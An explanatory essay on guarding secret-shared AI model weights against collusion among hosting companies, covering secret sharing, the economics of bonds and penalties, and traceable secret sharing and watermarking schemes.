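# Bonds, slashing, contracts and liability as deterrents to collusion among holders of secret-shared model weights

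## What are weight shares, and what would a penalty have to deter?

An AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training produces the weights, and a computer runs the model by multiplying and adding them with whatever the user typed. RAND, an American research organisation, describes weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for the training and without the monitoring that the developer applies to its own customers. A copy also takes up little storage. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) gives the size of Llama 2-70B, an openly published model with 70 billion weights, as 140 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company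 Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Developers (the owners of the weights) run many of their models on machines belonging to other companies (the hosts). To limit what it entrusts to any one host, an owner could split the weights into shares and give each host one. A single share is useless, but enough shares together reconstruct the weights, so the protection lasts only while the hosts keep their shares apart. Technology cannot force them to do so. Whether the threat of losing money can deter them from pooling shares depends on incentives, law and evidence, and pooling may leave no evidence.

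### Splitting one number among three hosts

Adi Shamir and George Blakley each invented secret sharing in 1979, and Shamir's version needs only school algebra. Suppose the secret is a single weight, 37. The owner does all its arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. It picks a random multiplier, here 12, to define the line f(x) = 37 + 12x. Host A receives f(1) = 49, host B f(2) = 61 and host C f(3) = 73. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0, which no host receives.

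Two points fix a line, so any two hosts can work back to zero:

- A and B find the multiplier from 61 − 49 = 12, and then 49 − 12 = 37.
- A and C find it from (73 − 49) / 2 = 12, and then 49 − 12 = 37.
- B and C find it from 73 − 61 = 12, and then 61 − 24 = 37.

Host A cannot work out the secret from its share alone. It knows only that the secret plus the multiplier leaves 49 after division by 101. If the secret were 0, the multiplier would be 49; if the secret were 90, the multiplier would be 60, since 150 also leaves 49. Each of the 101 possible secrets fits exactly one multiplier, and the owner chose the multiplier at random, so knowing the 49 doesn't make any secret more likely than it was before. More computing power would not help host A, because its share contains no information about the secret.

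The threshold is the smallest number of shares that reveals the secret. Here it is two, and the arrangement is called 2-of-3. In general, with a threshold of t, any t holders can recover the secret and any t − 1 learn nothing about it (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024, *Secret Sharing with Snitching*). For a higher threshold, the owner replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to determine. To share a whole model, the owner repeats the procedure for every weight.

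### Running a model without rebuilding it

An owner who wants to serve customers needs the hosts to compute with the weights as well as store them. They can do this directly on the shares, using secure multi-party computation. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying weights by inputs and summing the products, and both steps can be done on shares. If the input is 2, each host doubles its own share, which gives 98, 21 and 45 modulo 101, and any two of these are enough to recover 74, which is 2 × 37. (Revealing that one product would reveal the weight, so in a real model the hosts keep intermediate results in shares and reveal only the final output.) When the input is hidden too, the hosts must multiply two secrets, x and y. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes a way to do this with two parties. The hosts prepare shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product ab.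 They then reveal only the differences x − a and y − b, which look random to everyone. Since xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b), each host can now compute its share of xy.

All this messaging is slow. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the linear steps as efficient but says that the large matrices in language models magnify the overhead, and *SharedRequest* (2026) finds that computation and communication still limit such schemes in practice. According to *SecMoE* (2026), existing schemes use models like BERT and GPT-2, which are far smaller than anything a frontier developer sells. Gupta and colleagues run a 70-billion-weight model across two servers, with no extra work for the servers beyond ordinary inference. But the weights in their protocol are public, and it hides only the customer's question from the servers, which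 apparently takes much less work than hiding the weights.

### What owners do today

Frontier developers place whole weights with their hosts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model, and AWS copies the software into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) lists Claude as on sale through Bedrock and through Google's and Microsoft's platforms. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to verified security teams in the US public sector, is available in Amazon's GovCloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). The number of sites is growing. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises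 environments*, reports that regulated companies can now run Claude inside their own data centres, on machines that AWS operates.

Hardware keeps a host from reading the weights in such a place. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat full access to the weights as a requirement of inference, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet fast enough. They recommend a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. The hardware also signs a statement of which code is running inside. The owner still has to rely on the host's guarantee that nobody has extracted the signing key, and a successful attack on one host yields the whole model. The reason to split the weights is that with 2-of-3 shares, the attacker would need to succeed twice, at two companies.

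Splitting a model among several parties so that none can use it without the others remains a proposal. Martic, Leike and colleagues suggested it in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018). They chose to give each party a separate piece of the network because secure computation was too slow for training large networks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed both splitting and secure computation as unsolved. The nearest thing to a working trial is *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a scheme in which each participant holds one stretch of the network and the system keeps changing the pieces, so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. The paper reports that changing the pieces every 30 seconds added 3% to the response time on two models of roughly 0.5 and 1 billion weights. That is a small delay, but the pieces are not secret shares,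 because each participant can read the working weights in its own stretch. As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have announced a pilot that splits its weights among rival hosts.

### The non-collusion assumption

Every scheme of this kind relies on the non-collusion assumption, which is that fewer hosts than the threshold will ever combine what they hold. A group that reaches the threshold is a coalition, and the mathematics gives no protection against it. Gong, Henry and colleagues (2022) write in *Relax the Non-Collusion Assumption for Multi-Server PIR*, a study of private database queries, that the entire field of multi-party computation rests on this assumption. Designers usually state it without further discussion. *Split Happens* (2025), which trains a model across two servers, assumes that the two do not collude, and calls this realistic and consistent with other work.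 But that consistency only reflects a convention, and is little evidence of how two companies would behave if their combined shares were worth a fortune. According to Dziembowski and colleagues, the standard version of the assumption requires honest parties to leak nothing even if they could do so covertly and profit from it.

Other kinds of misconduct are easier to police because they can be detected. If a host goes offline, the owner's requests go unanswered. If it returns wrong answers, somebody can check them. Ethereum, a large blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain together), penalises participants who sign two contradictory statements, and the two signatures prove the offence. Pooling shares doesn't change a host's output. The host can copy its share from its own disk and go on serving correct answers on time. Hosts can then combine their shares on a laptop in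 another country, even after the contract has ended. Gong and colleagues say the same of collusion against privacy in general, which can take place anywhere and at any time, outside the system it defeats.

Timing matters more for weights than for the secrets Dziembowski and colleagues consider, such as sealed bids and embargoed documents. Those secrets become public on a known date, and the holders' deposits stay locked until after it. Weights have no such date, so a share copied this year stays dangerous for as long as anyone would pay for the model.

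A coalition can use the model without rebuilding the weights by feeding its members' shares into a joint computation that outputs only the result they want. Dziembowski and colleagues point out that no member then learns the others' shares or the full secret, so possessing either cannot be the test of guilt. Hosts of a secret-shared model would find this unusually easy, since they would already run the same kind of computation for the owner and could use it to answer a private buyer's prompts. Records of the conspirators' messages may not prove guilt either. Gong and colleagues assume, as the worst case, that a server can fabricate the transcript of a conversation, which lets every real participant deny it.

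### Knowing of a leak and knowing who caused it

To collect a penalty, the owner needs both detection and attribution. Detection means learning that the weights have leaked. This may happen by luck, such as when the model appears on a public download site, and it may never happen if the buyer runs the model in secret. The owner must then prove which hosts caused the leak, to whatever standard the penalty requires. A program that seizes deposits needs evidence it can check mechanically. A civil court requires proof that the claim is more likely true than not, and a criminal court requires much stronger proof.

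In the toy example, any two of hosts A, B and C can recover 37. If the owner finds 37 for sale, it can't tell which of the three pairs recovered it, and if it punishes all three hosts after a deal between two, it punishes an innocent one. A leaked share doesn't prove who leaked it either, because the owner created the shares and could have produced host B's 61 itself. Dziembowski and colleagues warn that an owner working with one host could frame another in this way. An owner that stands to receive the penalty would have a motive to do so. The weights may also have leaked from the owner's own systems, which presumably hold a whole copy. Cryptographers have designed tracing schemes that aim to tie a leak to particular holders, but plain secret sharing doesn't provide this.

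### Who would do it

A host company might decide to sell its share. A penalty works most directly in this case, because the company that gains from the sale also pays the penalty, and its managers can weigh the price offered against the penalty times the chance of having to pay it. The buyer could be an AI developer that the host itself owns. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would take the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI. Nothing in the deal suggests bad faith, but a host with its own AI laboratory would have a use for its customer's weights.

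An employee who steals a share from the host keeps the money from selling it, while the employer loses the deposit. A penalty on the company therefore deters the thief only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to restrict access and monitor its staff. Under 2-of-3 sharing, one stolen share is not enough to reconstruct the weights, but Gong and colleagues note that parties may collude without recognising each other. For example, a broker could buy a share of the weights from an employee at each of two companies without introducing them.

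A state can buy shares too, and it can offer more than all but a few deposits. It can also break in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the top two of RAND's five security levels for weights are meant to protect against attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable nations. An intruder who gets into two of three hosts has the weights without any host's agreement. Dziembowski and colleagues deliberately exclude this case from their scheme, since a single party with enough shares has no partner to betray it. The hosts in this case are careless at worst, and a penalty can only push them to spend more on defence. Finally, a state can compel disclosure by legal order, and then the host faces a penalty whether it complies or refuses.

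### The instruments

A bond is money or other assets that a host posts in advance and loses on proven misconduct. In slashing, a blockchain protocol holds the bond and automatically seizes it when it receives proof of a listed fault. Contractual damages are money a court or arbitrator orders a host to pay for breaking its agreement with the owner. Statutory liability comes from legislation, mainly on trade secrets and economic espionage, and can reach thieves and buyers who never signed a contract. Insurance shifts the loss to an insurer in return for a premium, and gives the insurer a reason to inspect how hosts look after their shares.

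## How large must a penalty be when most leaks go untraced?

Suppose two hosts could sell a model's weights for $2 billion. A $2 billion penalty would cancel the profit if they were certain to pay it. If they expect to pay only one time in twenty, the same penalty costs them $100 million on average, leaving an expected profit of $1.9 billion.

The economist Gary Becker generalised this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which treats an offence as a choice like any other. People commit it when they expect more from it than from using their time and money elsewhere. Let p be the chance of paying the penalty and F its size. An offender who cares only about the average outcome (economists call this risk-neutral) expects to lose p × F. The penalty therefore deters an offence worth G to the offender when p × F is at least G, so F must be at least G / p.

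*When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to groups that jointly hold a decryption key and calls p × F the group's exposure. In their example, a 0.4 chance of tracing the leak and a fine of $500,000 give an exposure of $200,000. That deters a leak worth $50,000 but not one worth $1 million. G must cover everything the group can earn from the leak, including later income if what it sold keeps working.

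### Detection, attribution and collection

For leaked weights, p is the product of the chances of detection, attribution and collection. Collection can fail even when the first two succeed, because a host that loses in court may have moved its assets abroad or may settle for a fraction of the claim. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) similarly separates the chance of detecting an offender from the chance that the investigation ends in a fine, and divides the harm by both. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) separates defendants who are never caught from those who cannot pay, two cases that earlier writers had treated as the same.

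Say the owner has a 50% chance of detecting a leak, a 20% chance of tracing a detected leak to the hosts responsible, and a 50% chance of collecting from hosts it proves guilty. Then p = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, and a $2 billion gain requires a penalty of $40 billion. Payment also comes late. If the hosts expect to pay five years after the sale and discount future money at 8% a year, each dollar of penalty is worth only 68 cents to them when they decide whether to sell, and F rises to about $59 billion.

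The chance of attribution is the least certain of the three. With the other two held at 0.5, it changes the answer as follows:

| Chance of attribution | p | Penalty if paid at once | Penalty if paid after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | $40 billion | $59 billion |
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | $160 billion | $235 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | $800 billion | $1,176 billion |
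| 0 | 0 | no finite amount | no finite amount |

These chances are invented, and apparently nobody has measured the real ones for model weights, but 0.05 isn't unusually pessimistic. Polinsky and Shavell cite American arrest rates of 13.8% for burglary and 16.5% for arson, and an estimate of 0.3% for drunk driving. Not every arrest leads to a penalty, and a burglary victim knows that something is missing, while the owner of leaked weights may not.

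If attribution is impossible, the expected penalty p × F is zero however large F is. Becker's well-known result is that, because policing costs money and fines cost almost nothing, the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to let p fall close to zero and raise F to match. This works only if some chance of punishment remains. The model of dishonest workers in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) meets this condition by assuming that a firm which spends nothing on monitoring still catches a few, because managers notice things in the ordinary course of work. That is reasonable for a warehouse, but when hosts pool their shares, the owner has nothing to notice. A confession or an informer might still identify them, so the chance of attribution is slightly above zero, but no one could put a figure on it in a contract.

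The coalition as a whole must stand to lose the $40 billion. Under 2-of-3 sharing, that is $20 billion for each host, provided the owner can prove the case against both. If the evidence identifies only one of them, only that host pays, so each would need the full $40 billion at stake.

Polinsky and Shavell use a slightly different formula because they ask what fine a government should set. Their optimal fine is the harm divided by the chance of paying it, so that people go ahead only when they gain more than others lose. An owner doesn't want to permit thefts even then, but it may still prefer to start from harm because it can estimate its own loss more easily than the price a secret buyer would offer. The resulting penalty can be much larger than one based on the buyer's price. If a leak costs the owner $5 billion and the chance of paying is 5%, the formula gives $100 billion. Real penalties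 are far smaller relative to harm. Polinsky and Shavell cite a finding that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33% of the harm, though that figure leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

### What the hosts have to lose

Nobody can pay more than they have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. To that person, owing $100,000 is no worse than owing $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose at most $100 million.

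A coalition whose members have $10 billion to lose between them expects to lose at most $500 million at p = 0.05, so a $2 billion sale is profitable whether the contract sets the penalty at $40 billion or $400 billion. Deterring the sale requires raising p to $2 billion / $10 billion = 0.2. To do that through attribution alone, the owner would have to trace four in five detected leaks instead of one in five. If a court could also seize the $2 billion from the sale, the coalition would have $12 billion to lose and p could fall to about 0.17, but people who sell stolen weights will presumably hide the proceeds.

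A host can also arrange to have little at stake, for instance by signing the contract through a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell discusses several remedies, including liability for parent companies and a minimum level of assets for anyone taking part in the risky activity. A minimum may shut out parties that ought to be allowed in, a drawback he returned to in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005). A small chemical plant might be able to pay for the harm it causes on average but not for its worst possible accident. Requiring each host to have $20 billion to lose would shut out almost everyone except the largest technology companies, several of which compete with the owner in AI.

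### What a large penalty costs honest hosts

Courts and tracing methods can wrongly blame an honest host. If such a host faces a 0.1% chance each year of wrongly losing $20 billion, its expected loss is $20 million a year. It will either turn the work down or add at least that much to its price, and more if its shareholders dislike the risk. With three hosts, the owner would pay at least $60 million more a year, even if no host ever misbehaved. Polinsky and Shavell note that law-abiding people usually far outnumber offenders, and that sparing the law-abiding this risk can justify a much smaller fine.

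Mistakenly punishing innocent hosts also weakens the deterrent. If a host faces a 5% chance of paying when guilty and a 1% chance when innocent, leaking raises its chance of paying by only 4 percentage points. The penalty needed to deter a $2 billion gain then rises from $40 billion to $50 billion, which makes each mistake more expensive. In the extreme case, the owner punishes all three hosts for every leak. A host that expects the other two to leak would then lose its money whether or not it joined them, so the penalty would not deter it.

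Paying the penalty to somebody other than the owner doesn't fully remove the owner's motive to frame a host. Dickens and colleagues imagine an employer that holds a worker's bond and must give it to the Red Cross if the worker shirks. The employer gains nothing from the donation, but can still threaten to donate the bond unless the worker accepts lower pay. An owner could make the same threat when a hosting contract comes up for renewal.

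Raising F may also reduce p. Polinsky and Shavell mention that when the punishment is severe, juries become less willing to convict and offenders try harder to avoid detection. A host with $20 billion at stake would contest the evidence for years. A penalty that takes everything for a small offence also leaves nothing to deter a big one. A host that has forfeited its whole bond for careless storage has no more to lose by selling its share.

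### Whether certainty deters more than severity

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment, p, deters a risk-neutral offender as much as doubling the penalty, F. Becker reports a common belief among people with judicial experience that the chance of punishment matters more than its size, and cites two studies from the 1960s that supported it. The studies compared rates of seven serious crimes across American states and found less crime where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier. The chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Becker inferred that offenders like risk, since a person who dislikes risk would respond more to the heavier punishment. Because these studies are old, compare states, and concern crimes such as robbery and car theft, they are weak evidence about how a company's board would weigh a $20 billion penalty.

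How employers behave is perhaps more relevant. Becker's reasoning implies that a firm should hardly monitor its staff and should instead take a huge bond from each worker. Dickens and colleagues found that firms did almost the reverse. American businesses were spending about $12 billion a year on security, with employee crime a major concern, and explicit bonds were rare. Workers have limited savings, but that doesn't explain why firms take no deposit at all. Courts also refuse to enforce penalties well above the actual loss. Dickens and colleagues give most weight to fairness, because people resent punishments that exceed the offence and managers hesitate to impose them. Hosts are companies with large balance sheets, so savings and morale would matter less to them than to warehouse staff. Courts would still refuse to enforce excessive penalties, and whoever held the bond would still be tempted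 to seize it unfairly.

Hosts act on their perceived chance of being caught, whatever the true chance is. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people often don't know the real odds, and that an authority may keep them secret, hoping people will overestimate them. An owner could keep its tracing methods secret for the same reason, but hosts also employ cryptographers, who would know how little evidence pooling shares leaves behind.

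### Taking the money in advance

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how to stop police officers and auditors from taking bribes. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, models the choice using the officer's wage, the wage available elsewhere, the bribe and the chance of detection. Suppose a bribe is worth $10,000 and the authorities detect one bribe in ten. A corrupt officer keeps the job and the bribe nine times out of ten, for an average gain of $9,000, and loses both one time in ten. To make honesty the better choice, the job must be worth $90,000 more than the officer could earn elsewhere. The employer can recover this expense by charging officers an entrance fee, which works as a bond because they earn it back by staying honest.

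An owner could pay its hosts well above the market rate and end the contract of any host it proved guilty. The owner needs no court order to stop paying, so collection would be certain and p would double to 0.1. The above-market pay left in the contracts at the time of the leak would still have to be worth $20 billion to the coalition. A bond has the same effect but uses the hosts' own money, which they cannot move out of reach beforehand.

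A bond makes the owner more likely to collect the penalty and shortens the delay between proof and payment, but it doesn't help the owner discover a leak or prove who caused it. In the running example, it cuts the required penalty from $40 billion to $20 billion, which is still twice what the coalition with $10 billion can lose. For a $10 billion bond to be enough, the owner would also have to double the chance of attribution to 0.4. If attribution is impossible, the hosts get the bond back at the end of the contract.

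Deposits work well in some markets. Dickens and colleagues mention that firms renting out bicycles, cars and video cassettes rely on them to deter misuse. A rental company can inspect a returned car and knows who had it. But a host that has copied its share can return the original in perfect condition, so inspection would not reveal the copying.

### When an employee steals the share

The sums so far are for a company that sells its share and pays the penalty itself, and they are different when an employee sells the share. Suppose a buyer offers an engineer $5 million for one host's share, and the engineer has $500,000 in savings. At p = 0.05, the engineer's expected loss is $25,000, regardless of the host's $20 billion bond. The host can threaten dismissal and claim damages, but it can't take more than the engineer owns. For this reason Polinsky and Shavell argue that prison may be worth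 using against employees even when their employer can pay for all the harm. They give bid-rigging as an example of misconduct that a firm may be unable to stop by threatening to fire people. A senior manager who arranges a sale to earn a bonus is in much the same position as the engineer, because shareholders bear most of the fine.

A penalty on the host company can still reduce theft by making the company supervise its staff better. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a theft by the host's staff contributes to a leak, and a 5% chance that the host then loses $20 billion. Its expected loss is $10 million a year. A new access control that halves the risk of theft saves the host $5 million a year, so the control is worth buying if it costs less than that. If the leak could never be traced to the host, the same control would save it nothing in penalties.

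The wording of the penalty affects how well it deters leaks. Under strict liability, the host pays whenever its share contributed to a leak, while under a negligence rule it pays only if its precautions also fell short of a set standard. Shavell shows that limited assets weaken incentives less under the negligence rule, because a host that meets the standard avoids liability entirely rather than just reducing its chance of being liable. Either rule could also discourage a host from monitoring itself. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by Jennifer Arlen on companies that avoid looking for misconduct by their own staff, since whatever they find and report could make them liable. Similarly, a host has a reason not to keep detailed records of who accessed its share, because those records could be used as evidence for seizing its bond.

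An owner can avoid part of the attribution problem by penalising bad practice before any leak happens. Polinsky and Shavell describe a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. The state can fine it $10 million after a spill, or $1 million for using the tank, and a risk-neutral company responds the same way to both. The smaller fine is easier to pay. Suppose that keeping a share on an unprotected disk adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a leak that would cost the owner $5 billion, an expected harm of $50 million a year. If annual inspections catch the fault half the time, the right penalty is $100 million, which a large host could pay and an inspector could justify without knowing whether anything had leaked. This would give careless hosts a reason to protect their shares, which would also hinder thieves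 and intruders who rely on carelessness. It would do little against a host whose managers had decided to sell, since they could pass every inspection and copy the share anyway.

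## Can leaked weights be traced to the hosts that pooled their shares?

Cryptographic methods can trace a leaked secret to the people who sold it, but only if what they sold still depends on their own shares or keys. A host that sells its own share can leave evidence of this kind. If a coalition rebuilds the weights and sells those instead, these methods can't trace them, because the weights are the same whichever hosts rebuilt them.

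### Catching a host that sells its share

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical collector who advertises on the internet, offering servers $100 for each share they hold of someone's secret. Each server that takes the offer runs its share through a function the collector supplies, which may encrypt the share, and submits the result. Once there are enough submissions, a program called a reconstruction box recovers the secret from them. With ordinary secret sharing, the servers run no legal risk even if the owner later obtains everything the collector had, because the owner could have computed every submission itself.

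To make the evidence convincing, Goyal and colleagues put a random string of bits into each share and hide it from the owner. The owner and the server generate the share together, using a secure computation that gives the server the string and the owner only a scrambled version. The scrambling is a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. If the owner later produces the original string, a judge can scramble it and compare the result with the record. If the two match, the owner must have got the string from something that left the server. This doesn't prove that the company sold the share, because an intruder could have taken it.

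The tracer extracts the server's secret string by experimenting with the box. Each bit of the server's ordinary share depends on the secret string and on a second string that the owner chose. The bit is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. The tracer runs the box repeatedly on the suspect's real submission, with invented submissions for the other servers, and changes the owner's string each time. If the secret string is 1011, comparing it with 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 gives 1, 0, 1 and 1, which are the secret string's four bits. Real boxes make errors, but a standard decoding method recovers the string from many unreliable answers.

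To identify a host that sold its share, the tracer needs the collector's functions, the box, the submissions and the owner's records from the day it created the shares. Goyal and colleagues write that there is no hope of identifying a seller without the submissions. They suggest that the owner might get them through a police seizure, by buying them from the collector, or by employing the collector from the start. The last possibility may deter hosts by itself, because a host can't easily tell whether a collector works for a rival or for the owner.

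The scheme would be hard to use for a model. Shares grow with the square of the secret's length, so a 128-bit secret needs a share of 16,384 bits, and a host's two terabytes would become about 256. The proof covers only thresholds of four or more, so it doesn't apply to 2-of-3 sharing. The usual methods of computing on shares don't work with the scheme. Goyal and colleagues built a separate protocol for servers that compute as well as store, but its guaranteed chance of tracing a seller is inversely proportional to the number of steps in the computation. If running a model takes a trillion steps, the guarantee is on the order of one in a trillion. The true chance may be higher, since the theorem gives only a minimum, but nobody could use that minimum to set a bond.

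Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024), in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, made the idea much more efficient. In their version, a group of servers smaller than the threshold builds its shares into a box and sells the box. When the buyer adds the missing shares, the box outputs the secret. The tracer only needs to give inputs to the box and read its outputs, and each share is only twice the size of the secret.

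The earlier toy example shows how this works. Hosts A, B and C held the values of the line f(x) = 37 + 12x at x = 1, 2 and 3, modulo 101. Boneh and colleagues instead give each host a random x. Suppose host B gets x = 20, so that its share is the pair (20, 75), because 37 + 240 leaves 75 after division by 101. B hides the pair in a box that takes one more share, draws the line through the two points and outputs its value at zero. The tracer feeds in two invented shares:

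- For (10, 0), the box outputs 26.
- For (10, 1), the box outputs 28.

Raising the second number by 1 raised the output by 2. If the hidden point is at x, the output rises by x / (x − 10) for each increase of 1, which equals 2 only when x = 20. The tracer checks which host has 20 and finds B. A real scheme draws x from a very large range, so two hosts almost never get the same one. The number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of shares in the box.

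Boneh and colleagues also require that a dishonest tracer be unable to frame an honest server, a property called non-imputability. They again use a one-way function, so the tracer can recognise a host's x when a box reveals it but can't work it out beforehand. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications*, point out that this design allows for a malicious tracer but assumes that everyone trusts the dealer. An owner that splits its own model is the dealer, and it would know every host's x unless it generated the shares jointly with the hosts. Baghery and colleagues add that some shared protocols need every party to know the others' x values, in which case producing host B's x doesn't prove that B leaked its share. Their own scheme leaves these values public and adds to each share a private number that the host picks.

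A seller can also design the box to resist querying. Baghery and colleagues object that a box that destroys itself after one query would defeat the two-query method. Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, prove an impossibility result for boxes that store earlier queries. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, show that boxes for which all the earlier guarantees fail are easy to build, and they offer stronger schemes.

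Other repairs change how the tracer tests a box and who can check the result. If the shares have a public record, a box can check each input against it and reject those the tracer made up. Luong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *TSS-PV*, avoid this by planting dummy shares in the record before any host could have built a box. Their prototype traced sellers in 0.23 to 78 seconds for groups of 32 to 256 parties. Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Public Tracing*, replace the designated tracer with a threshold of the parties, who trace the box together and give a proof that anyone can verify. Such a proof would suit slashing because the program that seizes a bond could check it without relying on the owner.

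### Catching a coalition that sells a decryption device

All these schemes assume that no group of servers large enough to recover the secret pools its shares. The sellers who answer the collector's advertisement may together hold enough shares, but they submit them separately or in groups too small to recover the secret. Threshold traitor tracing deals with coalitions that are large enough, but the parties in that setting hold shares of a decryption key, and any t of them can together read messages that other people encrypt. Some blockchain projects use such keys to hide transactions until the network has fixed their order. A coalition can profit by selling a decoder, a program that reads any message early.

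In common threshold systems, t parties can together work out everyone else's keys, so they can sell a master key that can't be traced to anyone, or the keys of innocent parties. Boneh, Partap and Rotem prevent this in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* by giving the parties keys that stay independent even when t of them cooperate. Each party gets a codeword such as 00110. Each position has a left key and a right key, and a party receives the left one where its codeword has a 0 and the right one where it has a 1. Each encrypted message uses one randomly chosen position and has a left half and a right half. Any t parties can decrypt it together, whatever mix of left and right keys they hold.

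The tracer builds a codeword for the decoder one position at a time, by replacing the right half of a message with random numbers. If the decoder still works, the tracer records a 0 for that position. If its accuracy drops, someone in the coalition must have held a key for the right half there, and the tracer records a 1. Two colluders with the codewords 00110 and 10100 can influence only the first and fourth positions, where their codewords differ, and the other three must come out as 0, 1 and 0. Real codewords are far longer, and colluders don't know anyone else's, so the tracer can identify at least one colluder with very little risk of accusing an outsider.

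The tracer needs a working copy of the decoder. Bhattacharyya, Bormet and colleagues, in *CCA-Secure Traceable Threshold (ID-based) Encryption and Application*, imagine a law enforcement agency buying one and running it on inputs of its choice. Most schemes also require a secret tracing key. The scheme in *Lattice-based Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2026) does not, so anyone can trace a decoder. It is also meant to withstand quantum computers.

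*Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited* (Bormet, Faust and Othman, 2026) finds that existing techniques are inherently vulnerable when the buyer belongs to the group that holds the keys. Presumably a decoder made for such a buyer can rely on the buyer's own key, so a tracer who finds only one name may identify the buyer instead of a seller. The paper proposes identifying several colluders. *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Partial-Insider Resilience* (Bormet and Othman, 2026) addresses buyers' decoders that use the partial decryptions honest parties publish in normal operation. Colluders can study these partial decryptions to avoid being traced or to frame the honest parties.

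The bond has to be larger if the tracer can name only one member of a coalition, because the penalty then reaches only that member. Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026) prove in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* that, with all existing techniques, naming nearly all t colluders requires encrypted messages whose size grows at least in proportion to t. This growth would matter little with two or three hosts.

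### Why rebuilt weights carry no trace

A decoder is traceable because its buyer wants to read future messages, so the coalition has to put working keys inside it. The buyer of a model wants only the weights, which are the same whichever hosts recover them, like the 37 in the toy example. Boneh and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their paper on traceable secret sharing, noting that servers that reach the threshold can reconstruct the secret and sell it directly, which perfectly hides their identity.

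Encrypting the weights and giving the hosts traceable keys would not help trace a leak, because the coalition could decrypt the model once and sell the result. Goyal and colleagues describe the same gap in pay television, where a subscriber can decrypt a broadcast and stream it anonymously. That subscriber has to keep streaming new programmes and may eventually make a mistake, whereas a coalition has to deliver the weights only once.

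Colluding hosts could also keep the weights in shares and sell the model's answers. Boneh and colleagues note in their paper on threshold decryption that colluders who run an anonymous decryption service can remember past requests and shut down when they receive a malformed one, which defeats tracing methods built for a simple decoder. They think buyers would dislike such a service because the colluders would see each decrypted message first and could exploit it. That objection is weaker for AI models, because people who buy a model's answers show the sellers some prompts, as customers of ordinary AI services already do.

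The tracing carries over to weights only when a host, or a thief on its staff, sells a single share. A broker collecting shares one at a time would risk exposure until the last purchase. Two hosts that trust each other can avoid this by pooling their shares before looking for a buyer. They can also run a joint computation that gives the collector the secret but none of the shares, a case that Goyal and colleagues leave to future work.

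### Marking the weights in advance

A watermark is a deliberate change to a model that the owner can recognise later and that hardly affects performance. The change may be in the weights or in the model's replies to a few unusual prompts. If every host holds shares of the same marked model, the watermark shows that a leaked file came from the owner's model, but not which hosts leaked it.

The owner could instead prepare a differently marked copy for each set of hosts. With three hosts and a threshold of two, it would make one copy for A and B, one for A and C, and one for B and C, and split each copy so that only that pair can rebuild it. Host A then holds a share of two copies. If the file marked for A and B turns up unaltered, A and B are the suspects and C is not. Any two hosts can still serve customers, using their own copy. For n hosts and a threshold of t, the number of copies is the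 number of ways to choose t hosts out of n. If a share takes up two terabytes, storage grows as follows:

| Arrangement | Marked copies | Shares per host | Storage per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 2 | 4 terabytes |
| 3-of-5 | 10 | 6 | 12 terabytes |
| 5-of-9 | 126 | 70 | 140 terabytes |
| 8-of-15 | 6,435 | 3,432 | 6,864 terabytes |

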